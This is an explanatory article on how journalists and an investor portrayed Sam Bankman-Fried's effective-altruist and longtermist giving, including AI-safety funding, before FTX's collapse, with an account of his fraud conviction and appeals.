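# How the press portrayed Sam Bankman-Fried's longtermist philanthropy before FTX collapsed

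## Bankman-Fried, effective altruism and the rise and fall of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried (born 1992) is an American former cryptocurrency executive who built the trading firm Alameda Research and the exchange FTX. He became a billionaire before he was thirty, and he told interviewers that he had got rich in order to give the money away. Some of it was meant to reduce the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity. In 2021 and 2022, magazines, newspapers, podcasts and one of his investors repeated that account with varying degrees of doubt. FTX failed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. People have argued ever since about what those who covered him should have noticed.

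### The ideas behind the giving

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord asked people to pledge a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. The Fortune article *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist* (Hoffower, 2022) described EA as a way of living as much as a way of giving, and named the philosopher Peter Singer as a key influence. Early members mostly favoured causes that were easy to explain, such as mosquito nets and campaigns against factory farming.

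Earning to give means choosing a high-paying career to donate much of the income. A trader who earns $400,000 and gives away half can pay four charity workers $50,000 each, but if she joined the charity herself, she would add only one worker. Defenders usually add that if she turned down the trading job, somebody else would take it and probably keep the money. The argument is weaker if the job itself hurts people, because that harm has to be subtracted from the good the donation does. It also leaves open how much harm a large enough donation could outweigh.

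Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Longtermists therefore worry most about existential risk, meaning any danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They reason that if a trillion people could live after us, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on average. Both numbers are guesses, and nobody can check afterwards whether a particular grant changed the probability, whereas a donor who buys mosquito nets can at least count them.

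AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. AI safety is the work meant to prevent this, and AI alignment is the part of that work concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many longtermists treat AI risk as their top priority. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century was about one in six, and he attributed more of it to AI than to any other single cause.

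Bankman-Fried also described himself as close to risk-neutral in his giving. A risk-neutral person judges a gamble only by its average payoff, however likely a total loss is. Such a person would choose a one-in-ten chance of $11 billion over a certain $1 billion, because the gamble averages $1.1 billion, even though it pays nothing nine times out of ten. Hardly anyone would do this with their own savings, because a second billion adds far less to their comfort than the first. Bankman-Fried argued that charitable money is different because so many people need help that later billions do nearly as much good as the first. Sound or not, this argument applies only to a donor's own money and does not justify gambling with other people's.

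### From MIT to the Bahamas

Over lunch in 2012, MacAskill presented Bankman-Fried with the idea of earning to give. Bankman-Fried, the son of two Stanford law professors, was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and already inclined to agree. After graduating in 2014, he went to Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm in New York. According to Hoffower, he later said that he gave away about half his salary there, to animal-welfare groups and to organisations building up the EA movement. He left in 2017, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded, and started Alameda that same year.

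Alameda made its early money by buying bitcoin where it was cheap and selling it where it was more expensive, for a time trading between the United States and Japan. Bankman-Fried recruited friends from the effective altruism movement by telling them they could earn a lot and then give most of it away. According to Hoffower, they instead reinvested the profits in building their own exchange.

That exchange, FTX, opened in 2019 and later moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas. It grew into the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. Customers left dollars and coins with FTX to trade, much as they might leave cash with a stockbroker. Alameda traded there too. The two companies were legally separate, but Bankman-Fried controlled both, so he had an obvious conflict of interest long before outsiders knew of a crime.

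His net worth peaked at $26.5 billion. Most of this was on paper, in his stake in FTX and in digital tokens. FTX had created some of those tokens, so the value of his fortune depended on other people's confidence in the company.

In 2021 MacAskill got back in touch to ask whether Bankman-Fried still planned to donate. In June 2022 Bankman-Fried signed the Giving Pledge, a public but not legally binding promise by Bill Gates, Warren Buffett and other very rich people to give away most of their wealth. He said he would keep 1% of his earnings, or at least $100,000 a year. FTX promised 1% of its exchange fees to charity and matched its users' donations up to $10,000 a day.

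Hoffower, citing the Associated Press, reports that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits had donated $190 million by the time of the collapse, most of it from Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives. That was a great deal of money for the charities, but only about 0.7% of his fortune at its peak. In his defence, he was thirty and could not easily have sold the rest, but the press encouraged readers to admire his plans far more than his record.

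### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, the part of the foundation most relevant here, made grants for longtermist causes, including AI safety. Its staff announced it in February 2022. They planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said they could spend up to $1 billion if they found enough good projects. By the end of June they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September they said they had committed more than $160 million. Some of the committed money was never paid.

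Nick Beckstead ran the fund. He was a philosopher who had earlier worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, another large funder close to the movement. The staff was very small for the sums involved. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit and Ketan Ramakrishnan worked under Beckstead, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. The fund took applications from the public and also gave budgets to outside "regrantors", who could recommend grants on their own judgement.

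All five resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They said publicly that they could no longer process grants, that they had basic questions about whether the business funding them was legitimate, and that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Recipients who had already been paid did not know whether the bankruptcy estate would ask for the money back. MacAskill wrote on Twitter that some of the goodwill towards FTX had come from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting. Hoffower quotes him as writing, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

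### The collapse and the courts

In early November 2022, after a news report raised doubts about Alameda's finances, customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them. Billions of dollars had gone to Alameda. The judges who later heard his appeal said Bankman-Fried had spent customers' funds "on real estate, political contributions, and investments" while assuring them that their money was safe (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, Associated Press). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, later put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. In March 2024, Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02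 billion, roughly the sum of those losses.

In April 2026 Kaplan rejected a motion for a new trial that Bankman-Fried had written himself and refused to let him withdraw it first, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). On 12 June the federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld his conviction, sentence and forfeiture.

One of Bankman-Fried's complaints on appeal was that Kaplan had stopped him from showing the jury that his investments were sound and that people would eventually have got their money back. The judges answered that this would not have helped him. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes their view that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". By the same logic, the good he hoped to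 do with the profits has no bearing on his guilt.

EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reports that customers have received a cumulative 105% of their allowed claims. This figure somewhat overstates their recovery, because the bankruptcy court values the claims at prices from 11 November 2022, so customers who held coins missed the later rise in prices. Some claims are still in dispute.

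Bankman-Fried petitioned the US Supreme Court on 10 September 2026. He wants the justices to decide whether prosecutors in a case like his may present evidence of victims' losses, and whether the forfeiture is constitutional. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* quotes a description of the forfeiture as a "crushing fine". The government had until 16 November to reply. EconoTimes checked the docket in late October and found that the court had set no date for deciding whether to take the case. Bankman-Fried still maintains that he is innocent, and told The Economist in a prison interview that month that FTX had suffered "a run on the bank".

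Bankman-Fried seems unlikely to receive clemency. He has applied for a presidential pardon, and the Justice Department listed the request as pending in June, according to The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). But President Trump had said in January that he did not plan to grant one. Hoffman (2026) pointed out in The New York Sun's *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn ‘Captain Ahab’ Judge* that the kind of pardon he requested takes effect only after a sentence has ended. Two senators, the Republican Cynthia Lummis and the Democrat Ruben Gallego, also introduced a resolution against clemency, which claims that the 25-year term "serves the interests of justice" (quoted in Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s pardon faces bipartisan pushback in Congress*).

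### The coverage of 2021 and 2022

The main pieces appear below in date order. Most came from news organisations. The exceptions are one piece from an investor in FTX, one from inside the EA movement, a YouTube video and a university podcast. Press and subject were sometimes connected. Bankman-Fried's family foundation, for instance, awarded a grant to Future Perfect, the section of Vox that covers effective altruism.

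- March 2021 (news): Theodore Schleifer, in Vox, *How a crypto billionaire decided to become one of Biden's biggest donors*.
- October 2021 (news): Steven Ehrlich and Chase Peterson-Withorn, in Forbes, *Meet the World's Richest 29-Year-Old*.
- January 2022 (YouTube): *The Most Generous Billionaire*, a short and admiring video interview.
- March 2022 (university podcast): the economist Tyler Cowen's interview for *Conversations with Tyler*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University.
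- April 2022 (news): Zeke Faux, in Bloomberg Businessweek, *A 30-Year-Old Crypto Billionaire Wants to Give His Fortune Away*.
- April 2022 (the movement): Rob Wiblin's long interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded.
- April 2022 (news): an episode of Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast about how people make money in crypto, with the columnist Matt Levine.
- May 2022 (news): David Yaffe-Bellany, in The New York Times, *A Crypto Emperor's Vision: No Pants, His Rules*.
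- August 2022 (news): Jeff John Roberts's cover story for Fortune, which the editors billed with the question "The next Warren Buffett?"
- August 2022 (news): Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in The New Yorker, *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism*, a profile of MacAskill in which Bankman-Fried also appears.
- August 2022 (news): Dylan Matthews, in Vox, *How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force*.
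- August 2022 (news): Naina Bajekal's cover story for Time on MacAskill and the movement, *Want to Do More Good? This Movement Might Have the Answer*.
- September 2022 (an investor): Adam Fisher, *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex—And Maybe You Should Too*, which the venture capital firm Sequoia commissioned and published on its own website.

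## How the profiles presented the man and his giving

Four profiles published over fourteen months show how the portrayal of Bankman-Fried developed. The earliest is Fortune's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the conscience of a crypto billionaire* (Zillman, 2021). Ehrlich and Peterson-Withorn followed in Forbes in October 2021, and Bloomberg Businessweek ran *A 30-Year-Old Crypto Billionaire Wants to Give His Fortune Away* (Faux, 2022) in April 2022. Sequoia posted the last and longest, *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (Fisher, 2022), on 22 September 2022, seven weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

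Sequoia commissioned the article from Fisher, whose author note calls him "a private historian" of people in technology, according to a post on the blog Notable & Quotable, *Sequoia Capital on its initial investment in FTX* (2022). The firm had about $214 million in FTX, according to Business Insider's *FTX investor Sequoia removed its glowing 13,000-word profile of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022), and it took the article down when it wrote off that investment. The economist Paul Romer, in *EA, FTX, and SBF*, presumes that the piece was meant to reassure possible investors, because FTX was short of cash by then. That may explain the timing of publication, though Fisher had done his reporting in the spring. Fisher was at least open about Sequoia's connection to FTX, describing at length how Bankman-Fried had won over the firm's partners on a video call.

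### The Corolla and the beanbag

The profiles made Bankman-Fried look admirable first by showing how little he seemed to want. Zillman described a 29-year-old in a grey company T-shirt who shared a flat with friends in Hong Kong and often slept on a beanbag next to his desk. He had been vegan for a decade. By the time Faux visited him in the Bahamas, he also had a Toyota Corolla. Faux thought Bankman-Fried's friends made him sound like a "capitalist monk". One said he had worked so hard in the early days that he rarely showered, and another said he had given up relationships because he had no time for them. Matt Nass, a colleague and childhood friend, said that every minute Bankman-Fried slept cost thousands of dollars, which meant fewer lives saved.

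Bankman-Fried explained himself more modestly, telling Faux that spending soon stops making a person happier and that he did not want a yacht. Faux also reported that Bankman-Fried planned to keep only about 1% of his earnings and give away the rest.

Fisher went much further. He spent a week at FTX, at a desk ten feet from Bankman-Fried's, and never saw him do anything but work, nap and play video games while working. Bankman-Fried had not owned a suit until he had to testify before Congress. He saw no point in fine dining and thought *Citizen Kane* was empty. Fisher began to wonder whether the man could feel pleasure at all, and asked Bankman-Fried's father, a senior colleague and the company therapist. He also asked Bankman-Fried one hard question, whether it was just luck that he was alive at what he considered the most important time in history or whether he had "a savior complex". Bankman-Fried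 granted that nobody should start out expecting to be in that position, but then dismissed the worry. Fisher left convinced that he was "actually as selfless as he claims to be", and wrote that he would trust him with his own money.

Fisher presented this as a feeling, and it is hard to treat it as much more than that. Indifference to cars and restaurants does not show that someone will give away billions of dollars. A man who wanted power, or who just liked winning, might live the same way. The better evidence is that Bankman-Fried gave away about half his salary at Jane Street, as both Faux and Fisher reported. He did so years before any magazine took an interest in him, which makes it difficult to believe that he invented the altruism for the press.

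Fisher was also less careful than Faux in describing the business. He opened by crediting Bankman-Fried with closing the so-called kimchi premium, the gap between bitcoin's price in much of Asia and its price elsewhere, and wrote that this quickly made him a billionaire. Faux reported that capital controls had blocked the trade in South Korea, and that the Japanese version earned Alameda about $20 million before the gap closed. Later in his article, Fisher himself described a trade that ran through Japan.

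Bankman-Fried's beanbag was a cliché almost from the start. In August 2021 the interviewer for Inside Philanthropy's *A Young Crypto-Billionaire's Nascent Approach to Giving* (2021) remarked that stories about him always mentioned it, and asked what else he would like them to cite. He suggested his fidgeting. When the news digest Newser summarised Faux's profile, it chose the headline *He's 30, Worth $24B, Drives a Corolla, Sleeps in a Beanbag* (2022). Newser also equated the 1% of his earnings that he kept with about $100,000 a year, which Faux had given as the minimum. Bankman-Fried had made more than $20 billion in about five years, at least on paper, and 1% of that is over $200 million, enough to buy the yacht without breaking his promise.

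### How much had he given?

The bluntest doubt appeared in Forbes, where Ehrlich and Peterson-Withorn called Bankman-Fried a mercenary and reported that he had given away $25 million, about 0.1% of his $22.5 billion fortune. He might have accepted that description, since Zillman had opened her profile three months earlier with his admission that he was in it for the money.

Faux questioned how Bankman-Fried was using his money in the meantime. He wrote that Bankman-Fried had so far donated less than he had spent on naming rights for the Miami Heat's arena ($135 million) and a Super Bowl advertisement (an estimated $30 million). He also saw a conflict between wanting to fix the world's problems and joining the powerful people who, in his view, help cause them. Bankman-Fried was by then a large political donor who lobbied Washington over the rules for his own industry. Faux asked, without giving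 an answer, whether someone who wants to save the world should first pile up money and power, or whether the pursuit will "corrupt him along the way." He wrote that Bankman-Fried saw no inconsistency, because he was investing to do more good later.

The arena comparison is a little unfair. The $135 million covered 19 years, or about $7 million a year, and it came from a company's marketing budget, not Bankman-Fried's personal spending. Estimates of the advertisement's cost also vary a lot. Roberts (2022), in *30-year-old billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried has been called the next Warren Buffett*, put it at a reported $6.5 million. Even with Faux's higher estimate, one year of the arena plus the advertisement comes to about $37 million, less than the $50 million that Bankman-Fried said he gave away in 2021. But Faux also mentioned $210 million for sponsoring a video-gaming team and endorsements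 from several sports stars, so FTX was clearly committing far more to becoming famous than its founder was giving away.

The figures in the four profiles are hard to compare, because each counted something different.

| Profile | Amount reported | What it counted | Share of his reported fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillman, July 2021 | $35 million | All giving to date, including $5.2 million to a political committee backing Joe Biden | 0.23% of $15 billion |
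| Forbes, October 2021 | $25 million | Giving to date | 0.1% of $22.5 billion |
| Faux, April 2022 | $50 million | The year 2021 only, by his own account | At most 0.25% of more than $20 billion |
| Fisher, September 2022 | No total | 1% of FTX's net fees, plus Alameda profits that could go to the FTX Foundation | Not calculable |

Without the political money, Zillman's total falls to $29.8 million, which is still more than Forbes reported three months later, so the two magazines must have differed about something else as well. Faux's figure for a single year is twice what Forbes gave as the total for all of Bankman-Fried's giving up to then. Bankman-Fried may have given a lot in the last months of 2021, or he may have counted more generously than Forbes did. By any of these figures, he had given away at most about a quarter of one per cent of his fortune.

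Fisher called the scale of the giving "massive", but his evidence is thin. He noted that 1% of FTX's net fees went to the foundation and that customers traded nearly $5 billion a day. According to Faux, FTX took about 0.02% of most orders. At that rate, $5 billion in trades would bring in $1 million a day in fees, and the foundation would get $10,000 a day, or less than $4 million a year. Fisher also cited a larger sum, Alameda's profit, which he put at about $100 million a year. Faux had put it at $1 billion for 2021. Fisher wrote that this money could go to the foundation but didn't report how much had.

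In UnHerd (2022) that May, the journalist Greg Barker called the same 1% "paltry" and complained that Bankman-Fried had started earning more and giving less. Bankman-Fried was probably giving a smaller share of his income than he had as a trader, when he gave away half his pay. But he was giving more in dollars, since $50 million is far more than half of a six-figure salary.

Fisher set out Bankman-Fried's argument for waiting to give. Using numbers he admitted were made up, Bankman-Fried supposed that money put into his business would grow by 20% a year, while the good a dollar could do would shrink by 5% a year as problems got worse. After five years, $100 million would become about $249 million. Allowing for the 5% annual decline, that would do roughly as much good as $193 million today, nearly double the benefit of giving immediately. He made exceptions for urgent problems, including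 AI, where money given late might be useless. The weak point is the 20% growth rate, which assumes the business survives.

He also told Inside Philanthropy that, to avoid putting off giving forever, a donor should give "some non-trivial amount" every year to stay honest and to prove to others that he was serious. It is debatable whether $50 million was non-trivial for a man with $20 billion. He told Faux that in 2022 he would give at least a few hundred million dollars, and perhaps a billion. The FTX Foundation and related nonprofits had donated $190 million by the collapse, so he fell short of even the lower figure unless he gave a great deal elsewhere.

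### Warning signs in print

Readers of these profiles could also have learned quite a lot about the business that was supposed to fund his giving. Zillman reported in July 2021 that Bankman-Fried ran both FTX and Alameda, that Alameda traded on FTX, and that American rules would not have allowed him to run both. Moving to Hong Kong had let him do so. Such rules exist because whoever runs an exchange holds the customers' money and can see their orders, and a trading firm he also owned might profit from either. But Zillman mentioned the arrangement in brackets, in a passage about how FTX got started, and then changed the subject.

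Faux also mentioned in brackets that Alameda had made $1 billion in 2021 and that Bankman-Fried no longer ran it day to day. This made the conflict of interest sound as if it had ended, although Bankman-Fried still controlled both companies. Faux added that many people used FTX partly to trade with Alameda. Neither he nor Zillman reported asking whether Alameda had privileges on the exchange that other customers lacked.

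Both were more alert to the dangers of crypto in general. Zillman quoted Lee Reiners of Duke Law School, who noted that buyers of FTX's digital versions of shares lacked the public safety net that customers of American stockbrokers have. Faux reported that FTX had once let customers borrow up to 101 times their collateral. He also quoted Gary Gensler, the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who had called crypto "rife with fraud, scams, and abuse". A reader would have concluded that the industry was dangerous and that Bankman-Fried was one of its more responsible people.

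Ehrlich and Peterson-Withorn reported in Forbes that about $11 billion of Bankman-Fried's $22.5 billion fortune was in FTX's own token. He could not have sold nearly that much without driving the price down. Much of the rest was his stake in FTX itself, so charities hoping for his money were in effect depending on FTX to stay popular.

Fisher supplied the most colourful signs, apparently without meaning to. FTX's lawyer described his main job to Fisher as writing up deals that Bankman-Fried had made on a handshake. At a staff meeting during the market crash of spring 2022, Bankman-Fried tried to limit spending by announcing that anyone thinking of spending more than $100 million should talk to him first. When Fisher explained why FTX needed to raise money, he listed "a charitable wing" alongside advertising and sponsorship as part of the effort to look respectable. He does not seem to have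 noticed that this fits badly with his later judgment that Bankman-Fried was selfless.

Faux had mentioned that Bankman-Fried's shared flat was a penthouse at the island's nicest resort. Fisher described it as an 11,500-square-foot flat on top of a six-storey tower above a marina full of yachts, with six bedrooms and two lifts, and probably the most expensive condominium in the Bahamas. Bankman-Fried lived there with nine roommates, though a footnote says that he had since moved out and was living alone. Fisher treated the penthouse as a place of rest for an exhausted man who otherwise slept on a beanbag. He knew that FTX owned a number of flats in the same development, but he did not say who had paid for this one. That matters because Judge Kaplan later found that customers' money had gone into Bahamas property.

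None of this showed that money was missing. The profiles also left out some important facts. Zillman, Faux and Fisher all failed to mention that FTX had no real board of directors, which *How SBF fooled everyone* (Roberts, 2022) listed among the red flags only after the collapse.

### Double or nothing

Fisher's main contribution was to explain how Bankman-Fried thought about risk. Fisher wrote that traders at Jane Street learn to be indifferent between $50 for certain and an even chance of $100. In his account, people who prefer either option are "suckers", because over the long run they lose out to the trader who is neutral. This is not quite right, since both options average $50 and always taking the safe one leaves a trader no poorer on average. A cautious trader falls behind only by refusing gambles with a higher average, such as an even chance of $110.

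According to Fisher, Bankman-Fried then applied the principle to his own life. His job at Jane Street was like the safe $50. To earn as much as possible for charity, he needed a career with a small chance of enormous wealth, even if he would probably end up with nothing, so he quit. When he started FTX in 2019, he gave it a 20% chance of success, and he went ahead because a fifth of several billion dollars a year was still a huge sum.

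Fisher pressed him on how he could justify this. Bankman-Fried answered by imagining a thousand people like himself. Some would succeed and some would fail, he argued, and a starving child would not care which of them sent the money. On this reasoning, insisting on being one of the successes is a kind of vanity. In Fisher's summary, someone who is going to give everything away is selfish if he does not "go for broke".

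This reasoning has some merit when applied to many altruists. If a thousand each take an independent one-in-five chance, around two hundred will succeed, and charities can more or less rely on the total. But Bankman-Fried was one person, and when he failed there were no 999 others to make up the difference. The calculation also counts failure as zero. Suppose success would bring $10 billion for charity, while failure would cost the exchange's customers $3 billion. A 20% chance of success is worth $2 billion on average, but the 80% chance of failure subtracts $2.4 billion, so the venture does harm on average. Fisher never considered this, even though he was writing about a company that held other people's deposits.

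The argument gets worse if the gambler keeps betting. Imagine that a donor with $1 billion can bet everything on a coin that comes up heads 51% of the time, doubling his money or losing it all. One bet has an average result of $1.02 billion, so a risk-neutral donor takes it, and by the same reasoning he takes the next one and the one after that. After ten bets the average is 1.02 to the tenth power, or about $1.22 billion. But he has a 99.88% chance of being ruined, because he has money left only if he wins all ten bets. The entire average comes from the 0.12% chance (0.51 to the tenth power, or one in 840) that he wins them all and has $1,024 billion.

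He could have divided his billion into ten separate bets of $100 million on the same coin. His average gain would be only 2%, but his chance of losing everything would be about 0.08%. Splitting its money this way lets a trading firm be nearly risk-neutral about each trade and still stay in business. The size of the stake is what matters, and Fisher left it out when he went from discussing trading to discussing life.

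Tyler Cowen (2022) put almost exactly this bet to Bankman-Fried in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a conversation recorded on 6 January 2022 and released on 9 March. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society. Cowen offered him a 51% chance of creating a second Earth against a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

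Bankman-Fried first wanted to know that the two Earths would never interact, because otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway and the doubling would be worth less. He also wondered how anyone could know that the offer was real. He then agreed to treat it as a pure hypothetical, though he did not explicitly say he would accept it. Cowen concluded that he would keep playing, and asked whether this would not end in nonexistence. Cowen was alluding to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has an infinite average payoff but no sensible person would pay much to enter. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

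He more or less accepted the conclusion and named no point at which he would stop, though the chance that anyone survives shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. People often say strange things about thought experiments, and his caveats were sensible. Judge Kaplan took the answer more seriously. At the sentencing he described Bankman-Fried as someone who would "flip a coin" over whether life on the planet went on. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, placed this remark next to the interview passage.

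Fisher seems to have known the interview, since two of Bankman-Fried's remarks from it appear in the Sequoia profile in nearly the same words. Just after discussing the bet on the Earth, Cowen asked whether utilitarianism had any implications that Bankman-Fried could not accept. Bankman-Fried replied that if he believed it did, he would want to take "a long, hard look" at himself, and went on to talk about the difficulties of infinite happiness. The profile puts the second remark in a passage about love among the roommates in the penthouse. It leaves out the bet and illustrates risk-neutrality with a choice over $50 and Bankman-Fried's decision to leave a good job.

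## How the coverage presented money for AI risk

Coverage of Bankman-Fried in 2021 said little about his worries about AI. By the autumn of 2022, AI was one of the first things writers mentioned when they explained what his money was for. The change partly reflected his philanthropy itself, because the Future Fund opened in between. But it probably also reflected the questions each writer asked and the publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published that August.

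### From a passing mention to the top of a list

In July 2021 Zillman named OpenAI among the recipients of Bankman-Fried's first $35 million. She described it in half a sentence as a research organisation working to ensure that AI benefits humanity, before turning to animal welfare and Joe Biden. She did not report how much OpenAI had received, or why someone trying to do the most good would choose it. When Inside Philanthropy asked Bankman-Fried about his causes a month later, he talked about pandemics, climate change and malaria. He came closest to mentioning AI when he said he hoped "emerging technology" could be steered in a good direction. In October, Forbes grouped AI safety with assorted other causes.

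Faux reported in April 2022 that pandemic preparedness was Bankman-Fried's top priority. He noted that Bankman-Fried was funding an advocacy group led by his younger brother, Gabe, and had given $5 million to the news organisation ProPublica to cover the subject. Faux mentioned AI once, alongside bioweapons and warfare in space, in a list of dangers that "sound like science-fiction plotlines". He did not mention the Future Fund, which had opened two months earlier and listed the safe development of AI first among its aims.

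In June, Fortune (2022) quoted Bankman-Fried's Giving Pledge letter, which described a duty to "the long run aggregate utility of the world". The phrase summarizes longtermism, but a reader new to the subject would have taken it as a grand way of saying that he wanted to help people.

Only the Sequoia profile listed AI first. Bankman-Fried told Fisher that some moments matter far more than others, and named three: the building of "super-powerful AI", the next pandemic, and the current state of American politics. Fisher never claimed that the list was ranked, and interviewed him in the spring, only a few months after Faux's visit, so the order is weak evidence that AI had overtaken pandemics among Bankman-Fried's priorities since Faux's article.

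By October 2022, AI safety needed little introduction. In the New York Times article *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk's Number*, Kulish (2022) asked MacAskill about advising billionaires. MacAskill answered that he would rather they spent their money on pandemic preparedness and AI safety than on yachts. The blog post *Defective Altruism* (2022) reprinted the remark about a week later.

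### Trillions of people and a tiny chance

Faux gave the longtermist argument one sentence, about a tiny chance of saving trillions of future people, and did not examine it. He followed it with a story that made the argument look eccentric. According to MacAskill, Bankman-Fried had briefly been excited about buying coal mines, partly to prevent emissions and partly so that survivors of a catastrophe would have fuel, but decided it was not cost-effective.

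In his August article for Vox, Dylan Matthews explained how one can arrive at trillions of future people. If the world's population settles at 11 billion and people live to 88 on average, about 125 million people will be born each year. If humanity then lasts another 800,000 years, which would give it the lifespan of a typical mammal species, there will be 100 trillion future people. Only about 117 billion have lived so far. Matthews also retold a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all later generations from existing.

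With this many future lives at stake, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction does more good than ordinary charity. Faux cited an estimate that $4,500 spent on bed nets saves one life, so the $132 million the Future Fund reported by June would save about 29,000. To match that, the same money would have to cut the chance of extinction by one part in 3.4 billion. Nobody could detect a change that small, so readers have to judge whether the grants reduce the risk at all.

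Matthews was the writer who took seriously the problem he called "sign uncertainty", a reasonable chance that an intervention makes things worse. His example was Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which was meant to support safety research. Matthews thought it might simply have sped up the arrival of dangerous AI. If a grant has a 51% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, and 100 trillion lives are at stake, it saves 2,000 lives on average. If the two percentages are swapped, it loses 2,000 lives on average. A long future multiplies mistakes as well as successes, and nobody knows the odds to within two percentage points. A year earlier, Zillman had listed OpenAI as if giving to it were plainly good.

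Matthews quoted Bankman-Fried admitting on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was not very confident about what to do on AI. Matthews accepted that the danger was urgent but had not yet given any of his own money to the cause. He had once thought the concern ridiculous, and changed his mind as AI improved. He cited a poll in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI would surpass humans at every task by 2059, and noted that this was within his own expected lifetime.

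That last point undercuts the way most of the coverage framed the issue. If AI had even a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive, that would be 80 million deaths on average, enough to justify spending money to reduce that risk without counting trillions of future people. Readers of Faux could easily have confused the tiny chance that a donation helps with a tiny chance of disaster. Ackermann (2022), in MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more*, encouraged the same confusion by defining longtermism as a belief about "unlikely but existential threats", although Ord, for one, did not think they were unlikely.

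Fisher had the best opportunity to test the reasoning when he asked about a "savior complex", because doubts that we live at the most important time in history apply to the whole case for urgent spending on AI. Bankman-Fried answered that "anthropic considerations", meaning arguments about what people can infer from existing at a particular time and place, might make the idea less crazy than it sounds. Fisher told his readers he would spare them the trouble and left the argument out.

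### Shares among the gifts

To show that Bankman-Fried acted on his fears about AI, Fisher wrote that he was "personally backing a slew of" alignment nonprofits and public-benefit corporations, including Anthropic and Conjecture. Fisher turned next to Gabe's pandemic nonprofit and the donations to Biden, so the whole passage reads as a list of money given away.

The word "backing" can describe either a donation or an investment, which makes the difference easy to miss. Unlike a donor, an investor gets shares in return and becomes richer if the company does well. Bankman-Fried's money had bought a stake in Anthropic, which builds AI models. Anthropic and Conjecture are companies, and even a public-benefit corporation, which commits itself to a social purpose in its charter, can sell shares and pay its owners a profit.

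Bankman-Fried may have had a charitable motive for investing in Anthropic. He might have thought the company would make AI safer, and he had promised to give away nearly everything he owned, including any profit on the shares. But the donation would come later, when he gave away the proceeds. Counting the purchase as philanthropy and then counting the shares as part of the fortune he would one day give away counts the same money twice. Calling the purchase philanthropy also assumes that funding an AI developer reduces the danger from AI, and Matthews's doubt about OpenAI applies to that assumption too.

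Matthews made a similar but smaller mistake when he wrote that the Future Fund had given out $132 million, because the fund's own total included investments as well as grants. Ackermann kept the phrase "grants and investments", but the recipients she named were all doing research. They included a Cornell academic working on AI alignment and an organisation studying the law of AI and biosecurity. She also noted that the fund expected many of its bets to fail and that its website did not define success.

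### The New Yorker profile

Lewis-Kraus (2022), in *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism*, gave the fullest account of how the money was affecting the movement. Because his subject was MacAskill, he could treat Bankman-Fried as one development in effective altruism. According to the standfirst, MacAskill set out to help the global poor, and his followers now worry about "runaway A.I." It raises the question of whether they have "seen our threats clearly, or lost their way".

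Lewis-Kraus began with arguments about medicine. Ord favoured a charity that treats blindness for as little as $25 a person, and MacAskill persuaded him that treating intestinal worms would do about a hundred times more good for the same money. Trials could in principle settle such a dispute, but AI safety has no comparable trials. Even for deworming this has been harder in practice, and Ackermann reported that researchers had since attacked the main study behind it.

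After the movement became rich, the Centre for Effective Altruism bought Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford built in 1480. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) puts the price at about £15 million. Gleiberman obtained the title deeds from the land registry after the centre stopped answering her emails. Lewis-Kraus described groups spending freely on recruitment, reasoning that one more Bankman-Fried would pay for thousands of students who gave nothing. Members could justify any luxury that saved them time by putting a high enough value on that time. Lewis-Kraus saw a resemblance to multilevel marketing, and quoted Josh Morrison, who runs a pandemic-response organisation, on the "Ponzi-ishness of the whole thing".

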